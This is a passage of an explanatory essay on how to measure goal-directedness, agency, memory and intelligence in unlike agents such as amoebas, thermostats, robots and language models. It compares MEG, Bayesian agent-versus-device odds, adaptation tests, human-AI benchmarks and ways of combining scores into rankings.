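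If the network can represent the true reward, the fitted score should be at least as high as the true one, but it is lower when the goal is a single square. The search can stop before it finds the best fit, so the fitted score is only a lower bound.

MEG can also only partly measure how far ahead a goal reaches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week. An observer can therefore detect a long-range plan early, but the near goal will predict the behaviour at least as well as the distant one.

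The comparison with chance also counts some systems as goal-directed that Dennett would exclude. If a ball on a hillside always rolls in the steepest of twelve directions, its MEG for losing height is the full 3.58 bits, about twice the amoeba's. Assuming that the ball has the goal of losing height predicts its path much better than assuming random motion, but gravity predicts the path just as well.

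### Is a goal a better guess than a mechanism?

Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical explanation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the description is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action towards it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

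$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents considered, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices. In the general version of the theory, shorter descriptions get more weight.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the contents of the square in front, while the agents headed for one of the balloons.

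| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wasteful path gets higher odds of coming from an agent than the direct one, partly because it is longer and so provides more evidence. The odds show how confident an observer should be, not how good the agent is. For the random path, giving each of the four directions equal probability would have predicted the moves better than either explanation, but the formula still favours the device because it compares only those two.

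On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like an agent if the agents under consideration could change goals, and otherwise like a device. This assumption matters for *Dictyostelium*, which changes targets when it starves.

Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so the odds between the two descriptions are about even. The descriptions differ much more in length for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network merely reacts, picking moves without searching ahead, but its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at Go".

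In an open dish, the amoeba is probably close to the thermostat, because the rule "grow where there is more attractant" is about as simple as the goal "get to the source". A maze would distinguish between the two explanations if the way out of a dead end led down the gradient. An amoeba that took that route would look more like an agent.

The verdict also depends on how we measure simplicity. A program in a general programming language can describe any agent as a device by including a planner, which adds a fixed amount to the program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing device explanations for computing time, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the planning in agent explanations isn't penalized. They propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

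### Would the behaviour change if its consequences did?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They object that a method based only on what a system actually does can mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No behaviour would stop the water better, but the rock isn't trying to stop it. By their definition, the rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

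They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, moves that way three times in four, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and choosing left with probability 0.30. An experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, in which case a mouse that wants cheese on the right should choose left.

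Further experiments can separate a goal from a means. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a chess program with fixed rules would keep giving checkmate even if checkmate now lost the game, while a program in training would learn to avoid it.

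The amoeba probably fails this test, as the thermostat does. If the attractant came from a poison, a cell that only follows the gradient would still crawl towards it. A single cell would pass only if it could learn, but the cell together with its evolutionary history would pass, because evolution could change the behaviour of later generations.

In the table, the entries for the ball and the amoeba follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

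| Test | Ball on a hill | Thermostat | Amoeba |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 3.58 of 3.58 bits | 1 of 1 bit | 1.8 of 3.58 bits |
| Agent or device | Device | About even | About even in an open dish |
| Adapts to new consequences | No | Only with its designers | Only with its evolution, unless it can learn |

The adaptation test gives the most sensible answer for the ball and the rock, but it is also the most demanding, because the experimenter has to change how the world works and give the system a chance to notice. MacDermott and colleagues add that it gives only a yes or no. It also requires the observer to label some variables as mechanisms, the rules by which other variables behave, and the same causal model can contain an agent with those labels and none without them. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG, by contrast, describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, and that two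 almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings.

### Is the goal only in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are cases in which trying and not trying look the same:

- A mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none.
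- A stone craves cheese but can't move.
- A mouse wants to reach a black hole, which will swallow it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard claim that by MacDermott and colleagues' definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This misreads the formula, which gives zero in all three of their examples because every policy does equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this for the stone. But the examples show that MEG can't distinguish a lack of desire from a lack of opportunity, since the mouse without cheese may want it badly.

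Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the goal, such as eating the cheese today, and the behaviour already observed may fit the goal with or without it. The simulated agent that seemed to want only the nearest goal squares is an example.

Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. Game theory has methods for handling this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Anyone calculating a chess program's MEG, for example, has to assume something about how its opponent plays.

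Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since the tasks were artificial sorting problems. They also acknowledge that a different classifier might have succeeded.

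Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They say that an observer has to make four choices before deciding whether a system is an agent:

- *Boundary.* Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity.
- *Source of action.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its own movement. Whether a causal model gives that answer depends on which variables it includes.
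- *Meaningful goals.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C. In fact, any behaviour fits the goal of a system that is indifferent to everything.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one.

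Defenders of the measures can accept much of this. MacDermott and colleagues say their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the agent's own actions count as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal, so they recommend leaving the actions out. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful when researchers state their assumptions.

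Experiments can also settle some questions about how specifically to describe a goal. Replacing cheddar with mozzarella, for example, tests whether a mouse wants cheddar or any cheese. Such experiments won't exclude every possible goal, but they distinguish between goals that would lead to different behavior after a change the experimenter can make.

Speed, like agency on this view, depends on a reference frame, but physicists can measure it because they have a rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another. Nobody has a similar rule for agency. Abel and colleagues concede that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain, which is Dennett's criterion. By that criterion, some frames are better than others, but the best one may depend on what the observer wants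 to predict.

### Where does the agent end?

One way to locate a boundary is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside:

$$I(\text{inside};\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = 0$$

For a cell, the blanket might be the receptors and other parts of the membrane through which it senses and acts. For the cleaning robot, it might be the sensors and motors.

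When the robot is in the kitchen, its map still contains information about the bedroom furniture that its present sensor readings lack. The blanket therefore has to include the history of readings from which the robot built the map, not only the present ones. An observer who tests only momentary states will fail to find a boundary in systems that remember something about their surroundings.

A Markov blanket also needn't be unique or belong to an agent. A cell has one, and the organ that contains it may have one too, which raises the problem of nested selves again. Fields and colleagues treat the boundary between a system and its environment as a mathematical construct, not a physical surface. They add that whether the two are separable at all depends on how one describes their joint state.

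Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for systems that carry information from their own past into their own future. If $S_t$ is the system's state and $E_t$ the state of its environment,

$$I(S_{t+1};S_t,E_t) = I(S_{t+1};S_t) + I(S_{t+1};E_t \mid S_t)$$

The left side is all the information the present contains about the system's next state. The first term on the right, which they call organismal individuality, is the information contained in the system's own state. The last term is the information the environment adds, and when it is large, the system is mostly driven from outside. They also define a colonial form, $I(S_{t+1};S_t \mid E_t)$, which is the information the system's state adds when the environment is already known.

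The agent in the flipping world, which stores the side where it last saw food, has an organismal score of 0.53 bits. Its colonial score is zero, because an observer who knows the food's current location learns nothing more from the agent's memory. A light switch in an unknown position that nobody ever touches scores 1 bit on both, which is reasonable for a measure of persistence but not for a measure of agency. An observer also can't simply choose the boundary with the highest organismal score, because adding an unrelated hard drive full of unchanging data to the robot would raise that score.

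The choice of boundary can change a memory score without any change in behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot scanned 40 squares of floor yesterday, each equally likely to be blocked or clear, and stored the result in its map. Its memory score for that scan is 40 bits. An engineer then moves the map to a remote server, and the robot downloads only the two squares directly ahead but cleans as before. Its score is still 40 bits if the boundary includes the server, but only 2 bits if it doesn't.

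| Boundary | Map on board | Map on server |
|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 40 bits | 2 bits |
| Robot and server | 40 bits | 40 bits |

If the boundary is the robot's casing, the map becomes part of the environment and the downloads become sensor readings. Uploading a scan becomes an action that affects later readings, so it can count towards empowerment, and part of what counted as the robot's memory now counts as control. The robot's MEG doesn't change as long as the observer describes its decisions and goals with the same variables.

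Ten robots that share one map on a server have 40 bits of memory in total. Each robot also has 40 bits if we count the server as part of it, which seems natural because the robot depends on it. Adding the ten scores would therefore give 400 bits by counting the same memory ten times. It is safer to report the score for each boundary and not add the scores of agents that overlap.

When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a person and a robot assistant with the same utility, it labels the pair as one agent, which they consider a mistake. Levin defines parts that work towards a common goal as one agent, so by his definition the label could be right. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning program has one part that acts and another that predicts the rewards. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, but an equally accurate model with fewer variables contains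 one.

### What does it take to change a system's behaviour?

Levin suggests a more practical approach in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He ranks systems along an "axis of persuadability" by the kind of intervention that best changes their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat needs only a new set point, and whoever turns the dial doesn't have to understand the wiring. A dog can learn from rewards and punishments, and a person may change course after hearing a good reason. Further along the axis, the intervention requires less knowledge of the mechanism because the system makes more of the change itself.

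If changing one part of a system makes the rest work towards a new end state, that part probably stores a goal, or set point. Levin cites flatworms in which briefly disturbing the electrical signals between cells causes a fragment to grow two heads. When experimenters later cut these worms in plain water, without disturbing the signals again, the pieces still grow two heads, although their genes are normal. The disturbance seems to have changed the body plan that the tissue restores.

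The axis is ordinal, so it can't show how much more persuadable a dog is than a thermostat. The amoeba is hard to place on it. An experimenter can steer the amoeba by moving the attractant, but that changes its input, not its goal. The protrusion model has no stored target to reset, and training would require the cell to learn. A chess program's place depends on its design, since an engineer can edit the evaluation rule of one program and retrain another by rewarding different results.

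A system's place on the axis also depends on who is trying to change it. A person will seem impossible to persuade if the argument is in a language they don't know, and a thermostat will seem to need rewiring if its dial is hidden.

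## What happens when unlike agents are tested together?

Researchers have given the same tests to people and programs several times. In 2011 a simple learning program did as well as a group of university staff and students, which the researchers took as a sign that their test was flawed. In later experiments, children beat programs on most tasks, but the programs' scores depended a good deal on their training and on how they controlled their simulated bodies. Researchers have mostly tested cells in separate experiments, so comparing cells with people or programs requires converting the results into a shared unit such as bits per second.

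### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test. Each environment is a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around it, repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a subject that moves at random can expect an average of zero. Subjects can see the whole network but must work out which character is which.

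The test has seven environments. The smallest allows 20 moves and the largest 80. All seven together allow 350 moves, which take about 23 minutes at the expected pace of four seconds a move. People see the cells as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, since a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given the answer away. The program receives a description of what each cell contains.

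The human subjects were 20 members of a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and updates it after every reward. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($P = 0.506$). But with so few subjects, the result doesn't show that they performed equally well. Calculations from the reported statistics suggest the data are consistent with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09.

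Both humans and the Q-learning program did worse in environments with more complicated patterns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the characters' sequence of moves and measuring the length of the result. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for humans. The human correlation may be weaker because people remembered earlier environments, whereas the program started afresh in each one.

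The program was also helped by tuning before the test. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. This came to four billion steps, while the test itself had 350 moves. In the combination they chose, a reward one step later counts for 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later for 12 per cent. If a program that gives so little weight to later rewards can keep up with people, the test probably doesn't require much planning.

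Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They blamed the way the test samples environments. Favouring short programs produces many simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction, even in the complex cases. They wanted environments in which subjects build on what they learned earlier and deal with others that react to them, unlike Good and Evil, which never react to anything.

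This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a ranking that the test was supposed to provide. The researchers knew beforehand that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so they could tell the result was wrong. Nobody has such a ranking for an amoeba and a cleaning robot.

### Children in a virtual laboratory

The Animal-AI environment takes its tasks from experiments on animals. The subject controls a ball in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Touching a green or yellow sphere earns points, touching a red one ends the attempt, and the score falls over time. The tasks include mazes, rewards that roll out of sight, and food that the subject can reach only by using another object as a tool. For a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects the arena could contain but submitted their programs without seeing the 300 test tasks.

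Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of those tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. The children had twice as long as the programs, to allow for slower reactions. On average, 52 children earned 61 per cent of the available points, and 30 programs from the competition earned 34 per cent. The best program earned 49 per cent.

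These averages exclude 7 children and 24 programs that failed too many of the four easiest tasks. The gap between the children and all the programs developers submitted was presumably wider than the averages suggest.

The results by level are more informative than the averages. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen program outscores a randomly chosen child, so 50 per cent would mean no difference.

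| Level | What the subject has to do | Chance that the program scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Choose the better of several visible rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Find a way around obstacles | 3% |
| 7 | Carry on when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8 | Remember a reward that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 10 | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The programs did about as well as the children at choosing between visible rewards but almost always lost to them when an obstacle stood in the way. The figure for tool use, 25 per cent, is closer to the children's level than the figure for obstacles because the children also did badly at tool use. On a task that nobody could solve, the figure would be 50 per cent.

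Some programs seem to have learned shortcuts. The programs' scores on a simple search for food changed sharply when the arena's walls, floor and ceiling were oddly coloured. Their results also differed between two versions of a maze that varied only in the positions of the subject and the reward. The children coped with both kinds of change. Neither a single score for "finding food" nor a test that used only familiar colours would have revealed this weakness.

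### The same algorithm, first and sixty-first

A later paper from the project, *The Animal-AI Environment*, ran newer programs on all 900 versions of the tasks. One, Dreamer-v3, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Another, PPO, adjusts its policy directly, without such a model. A third followed a few hand-coded rules, such as heading for any reward it detected, and a fourth acted at random.

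Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, the hand-written rules 27th, the random program 60th and PPO 61st. Unlike the competition entrants, Dreamer-v3 and PPO had the advantage of having practised on one version of every test task.

PPO scored low, but the programs that came first and second in the competition were also versions of PPO. Their developers had customised the algorithm and designed their own series of practice tasks. The winner practised for 70 million steps, but the runner-up practised for only 20 million, fewer than the low-scoring PPO's 25 million, so the amount of practice can't explain the gap. Calling any of these results "the score of PPO" would be misleading, since the algorithm, its modifications and its training all contribute.

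The two leading programs in the competition beat the children at retrieving food in the open and matched them at choosing between rewards. The levels that tested causal reasoning, keeping track of hidden objects, and judging quantities were hard for both the children and the programs. The comparison is approximate because the children played only four tasks per level, while the programs played 90.

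Another experiment copied the chambers in which rats and pigeons learn to press a lever for food. The subject had to press a button and then collect the reward that appeared. PPO never learned this when it practised only the full task. When it began practice directly in front of the button and was moved further away in stages, it learned to solve some versions but still did no better than chance overall. Dreamer-v3 learned both ways but did significantly better with staged practice.

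PPO's failure on the full task shows only that one kind of practice didn't produce the skill. Animal researchers have run into the same problem. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), the design of some experiments hid dogs' grasp of object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of sight. Later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs do understand it.

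### Language models at the controls

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same 40 Animal-AI tasks. Each model received a picture of the arena, could write down its reasoning, and then answered with short commands to move a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. Each model attempted every task three times.

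The models solved some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the later ones. The children did better at every level. In a second experiment, the models first received a worked example of a simple task, much as the children had watched a two-minute video. The example made no consistent difference, although GPT-4o improved enough on the obstacle tasks to reach the lower end of the children's range.

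The models had a much clumsier interface than the children, who could change direction at any moment. A model received its next picture only after it had finished a movement, so if it turned around, it could miss a reward that was in view only partway through the turn. The models often missed a reward narrowly and had to turn back. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task, to save money. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may have been a bigger obstacle than reasoning in some tasks, so the low scores are weak evidence about what the models understood. All three models date from mid-2024, and the scores don't describe later models.

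*Butter-Bench* (2025) uses a real robot but removes much of the steering problem. The language model chooses the robot's destination as coordinates on a gridded map, and other software handles the driving. The model can also take photographs and exchange messages with people. The task is to pass someone the butter, which requires finding the way, interpreting what people want and making reasonable assumptions. The best model completed 40 per cent of the test and people averaged 95 per cent, so clumsy steering can't be the only reason people did better.

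Language models also did worse in two other comparisons from this period. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* presented many of its tests in both text and pictures, and the models scored close to chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports on an October 2025 study in which 517 people and three models explored 43 small environments, then had to predict what they couldn't see, plan a series of actions, or notice that something had changed. People did better across all the environments. These studies are good evidence about the models they tested, but a newer model could change the result within months.

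### Several measures on the same small brains

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Larissa Albantakis applied several candidate measures of autonomy to the same agents, rather than giving one test to different agents. The agents were small simulated creatures that had evolved to navigate a space. Only one of the task's two versions required the creature to learn and remember an association. Because each simulated evolution ran independently, it produced creatures that succeeded at the same task with very different internal wiring.

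Testing unlike agents together makes it possible to separate two kinds of measure. The first depends on what an agent senses and does, and reflects the demands of the task. It gives the same score to any two agents that respond identically to every input. The second depends on how an agent's internal parts affect one another, so it can give different scores to agents that behave in the same way.

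Integrated information is an example of the second kind. Roughly, it measures how much a system's parts do together beyond what they would do separately. It is zero for a circuit whose signals only flow one way, from sensors to motors, but it can be high for a circuit with internal loops. A one-way circuit with enough parts can imitate a looped one for a limited period, and the two would then look equally capable to an experimenter who watched them navigate.

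Integrated information can differ between two creatures that navigate equally well. Whether that counts against it depends on what one wants to measure. The difference doesn't help predict how well a creature will navigate, but it may be what matters most for deciding whether a system acts from its own internal causes, as Albantakis wanted to do. So even in a simulation where every connection is visible, the measures don't all capture the same property.

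### A bacterium and a typist

Information rates for a bacterium and a person can be measured in the same unit, bits per second. *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper limit on how fast a bacterium can climb a chemical gradient, given how quickly it gains information about the gradient. The paper also reports measurements of speed and information rate in real cells. In shallow gradients, the cells gained on the order of 0.01 bits of information a second.

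*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second and tumbles between them to face a new direction. In a chemical gradient, it gets only 0.01 bits of information a second about its direction, so it times its tumbles with far less than the one bit needed to tell whether it is heading up or down the gradient. It still climbs at more than half the maximum speed possible with that much information. This is one of the more useful results for comparing unlike agents because the maximum gives a standard for judging how well the cell uses its information. The same ratio of actual to maximum speed could be calculated for a robot in a gradient.

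Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimate that people act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They reach a similar estimate for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. An expert who memorises the arrangement in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the flow of data into the human senses at about a billion bits a second.

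In their reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object mainly that the estimate covers deliberate choices but leaves out the constant adjustments that keep a body upright and moving. A typist, for example, also balances on a chair and corrects the path of each finger. Attempts to make robots do this have shown that it takes a lot of information.

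The figure of 10 bits a second also depends on how likely each alternative is assumed to be. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, and the same typing speed would give 47 bits a second. Zheng and Meister can reply that nobody reaches 47, because people type random letters much more slowly than English. But then the figure of 10 relies on a model of what the typist already knows, in this case English.

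The typist's figure of 10 and the bacterium's figure of 0.01 measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that a person handles a thousand times as much information as a bacterium. The bacterium's figure is the information its signalling gains about one feature of its surroundings, while the typist's is the information in a chosen sequence of actions. It would be fairer to compare the bacterium's figure with how much a person learns per second about the direction of a faint smell, or the typist's with how much of a bacterium's swimming depends on anything other than chance.

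### Can a single cell learn?

An amoeba can pass several of the tests in earlier sections, such as the alternating game for food, only if it can learn.

People have claimed to train single cells since at least the 1950s. Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, which eat bacteria. Afterwards, more cells gathered on a clean wire in that dish than in untrained dishes. Donald Jensen objected that the cells might have been drawn by bacteria left in the water where the wire had been. Gelber disputed this, and researchers never settled the matter.

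Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed such claims in *Where association ends*, which covers associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. Associative learning means connecting one event with another, as when a dog learns to expect food after hearing a bell. They found good evidence for it in several groups of invertebrates but didn't consider the evidence in single cells conclusive, partly because of problems with replication. The question remains open, because a failed replication may mean that the original result was an accident or that the second laboratory missed some condition the cells needed.

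Evidence for simpler kinds of learning is better. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell about a millimetre long, contracts when jolted but stops reacting after repeated harmless jolts. In *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023), Rajan, Makushok and colleagues used an automatic device to deliver identical jolts and followed each cell separately. They found that each cell switches abruptly from a high chance of contracting to a low one, whereas earlier studies had suggested a gradual change. The average across cells declines smoothly because different cells switch at different times.

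This matters for measuring memory in bits. A smooth decline suggests that a cell has many possible memory states, but a switch with two positions can store at most one bit. The cell may also keep other records of its past, such as a count of jolts leading up to the switch, so its total memory may exceed one bit.

Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) tested whether spaced repetition, which helps people remember, also affects human cells outside the brain. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, they exposed laboratory cell lines to chemicals that trigger some of the same signals that learning triggers in neurons. Four spaced pulses made the cells produce a light-emitting protein more strongly and for longer than one continuous pulse. The cells therefore registered the timing of past signals. The experiment didn't require them to connect two events or use the memory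 to reach a goal, so it doesn't fill the gap that Loy and colleagues found.

### Scales for software

Two recent methods compare a wide range of programs by placing tasks and agents on the same scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present one of them in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, lists as published in *Nature*. A language model uses 18 rubrics to rate how much a question demands of particular abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as reasoning or awareness of one's own uncertainty. A program's ability on each rubric is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

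Zhou and colleagues used 63 tasks to produce profiles of 15 language models. The profiles predicted whether a model would get a new question right, including kinds of question that weren't used to build them. A single average is less useful in practice, since it doesn't show that a model with strong reasoning may fail a question because it lacks a fact. A difficult task also keeps its rating when better models arrive. But the rubrics describe demands that people recognise in written questions, so an amoeba would score at the bottom of every scale because it can't read.

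The other scale comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to those times. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, at "at least 16 hours". That is the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the result is a lower bound.

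The hours in this horizon describe how long a person would need for the task, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time. Despite the name, they don't measure how far ahead the model predicts, or how far into the future its internal state carries information. If a skilled person needs 16 hours to multiply a long list of large numbers by hand, a pocket calculator that does the same job in minutes would get a 16-hour horizon on that kind of task, although it predicts nothing.

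An amoeba has no time horizon in METR's sense. It can't attempt the software tasks, and there are no skilled humans who perform its own tasks and could be timed. A person could steer a drop of liquid up a chemical gradient with a microscope and a pipette, but the time would depend more on the person's equipment than on the difficulty of the amoeba's problem. For the cleaning robot, someone could time a human cleaner with a broom. If the robot can clean floors that take a person three hours, it would have a horizon of three hours. A larger battery might raise that to six without changing how the robot decides where to go.

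## Is a single ranking possible?

Combining several measures into one score gives a ranking of cells, robots and programs, but the order depends on how much strength in one ability is allowed to make up for weakness in another. Some researchers still look for a single score. Others report several measures side by side, and others doubt that comparing such unlike agents makes sense.

### When one agent is better at everything

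One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Here are three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Memory (bits) | Prediction horizon (seconds) | Control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 2 |

A dominates B. C has the longest horizon but the least memory and control, so dominance cannot rank it against A or B.

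One agent dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Ranking agents this way has the advantage that units don't matter, since 10 seconds is longer than 5 seconds even when both are converted to minutes. However, it ranks fewer pairs of agents as the number of dimensions grows. If scores on $d$ dimensions are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two agents dominates the other is $2^{1-d}$. That is one in four for three dimensions and one in 131,072 for 18, the number of rubrics in Zhou and colleagues' profiles of language models. Real abilities often go together, which would raise these chances. Leike and Hutter proved that when the comparison covers all computable environments, no agent dominates another.

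### Adding and multiplying

To rank the remaining pairs, one can add the three scores or multiply them.

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, horizon in seconds | 56 | 29 | 107 | C, A, B |
| Sum, horizon in minutes | 46.2 | 24.1 | 8.7 | A, B, C |
| Product, horizon in seconds | 2,400 | 400 | 1,000 | A, C, B |
| Product, horizon in minutes | 40 | 6.7 | 16.7 | A, C, B |

A stays ahead of B throughout because it dominates B. C drops from first to last when the horizon enters the sum in minutes instead of seconds. Multiplying the horizon's weight by 60 would restore the original order, but someone still has to decide how many bits of memory should count as much as one second of foresight.

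López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, have to combine unlike quantities in their measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills while staying viable:

$$VCSA = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{viable}}}{\epsilon + \sum_j \lambda_j\, c_j / c_j^{\text{ref}}}$$

The numerator is the system's improvement in performance, counted only while the system remains viable. The $c_j$ are the amounts of data, energy, development and time it requires. Dividing each amount by a reference value $c_j^{\text{ref}}$ removes the units. The weights $\lambda_j$ sum to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to register the weights and reference values in advance and report the separate amounts with the score.

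Registration stops researchers from picking convenient reference values afterwards, but it doesn't show which values are right. If we divide the three agents' scores by A's figures and add the results, C leads A 10.5 to 3. If we divide by C's figures instead, A leads 11.1 to 3.

Multiplying avoids this problem, because changing a unit multiplies every agent's product by the same factor. But a product still fixes how much of one ability offsets a loss of another, since doubling the horizon exactly makes up for halving the memory. Squaring the horizon before multiplying would change that trade-off and put C first, with 100,000 to A's 24,000. The two formulas for the size of a light cone differed in the same way. A product also gives zero to any agent that lacks one of the abilities. A weather program that controlled nothing would score zero, the same as a stone, even if it had ten years of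 records and could reliably forecast next week's weather.

A ranking by product can also change when a change in measurement adds to a score instead of multiplying it. Suppose all three agents move on an open floor, where each halving of the grid cells' width adds two bits to an agent's control. After seven halvings, A and C both have a product of 8,000. Although no agent has changed, C leads by 9,000 to 8,800 after the eighth.

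### Environments as voters

One could avoid exchange rates by asking only which agent does better in each environment, and then letting the environments vote. A simple majority can fail, as it does for these three agents:

| Environment | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q in two environments, Q beats R in two, and R beats P in two, so a majority vote across the environments produces a cycle and gives no single ranking.

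Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* looks for a voting rule that always gives a consistent ranking. For any two agents, each environment votes on three statements: the first agent is more intelligent, the second is, or they are equal. Alexander wants the rule to have two properties. If every environment ranks one statement above another, the result should too (unanimity). How the result ranks two statements should depend only on how the environments rank those two (independence).

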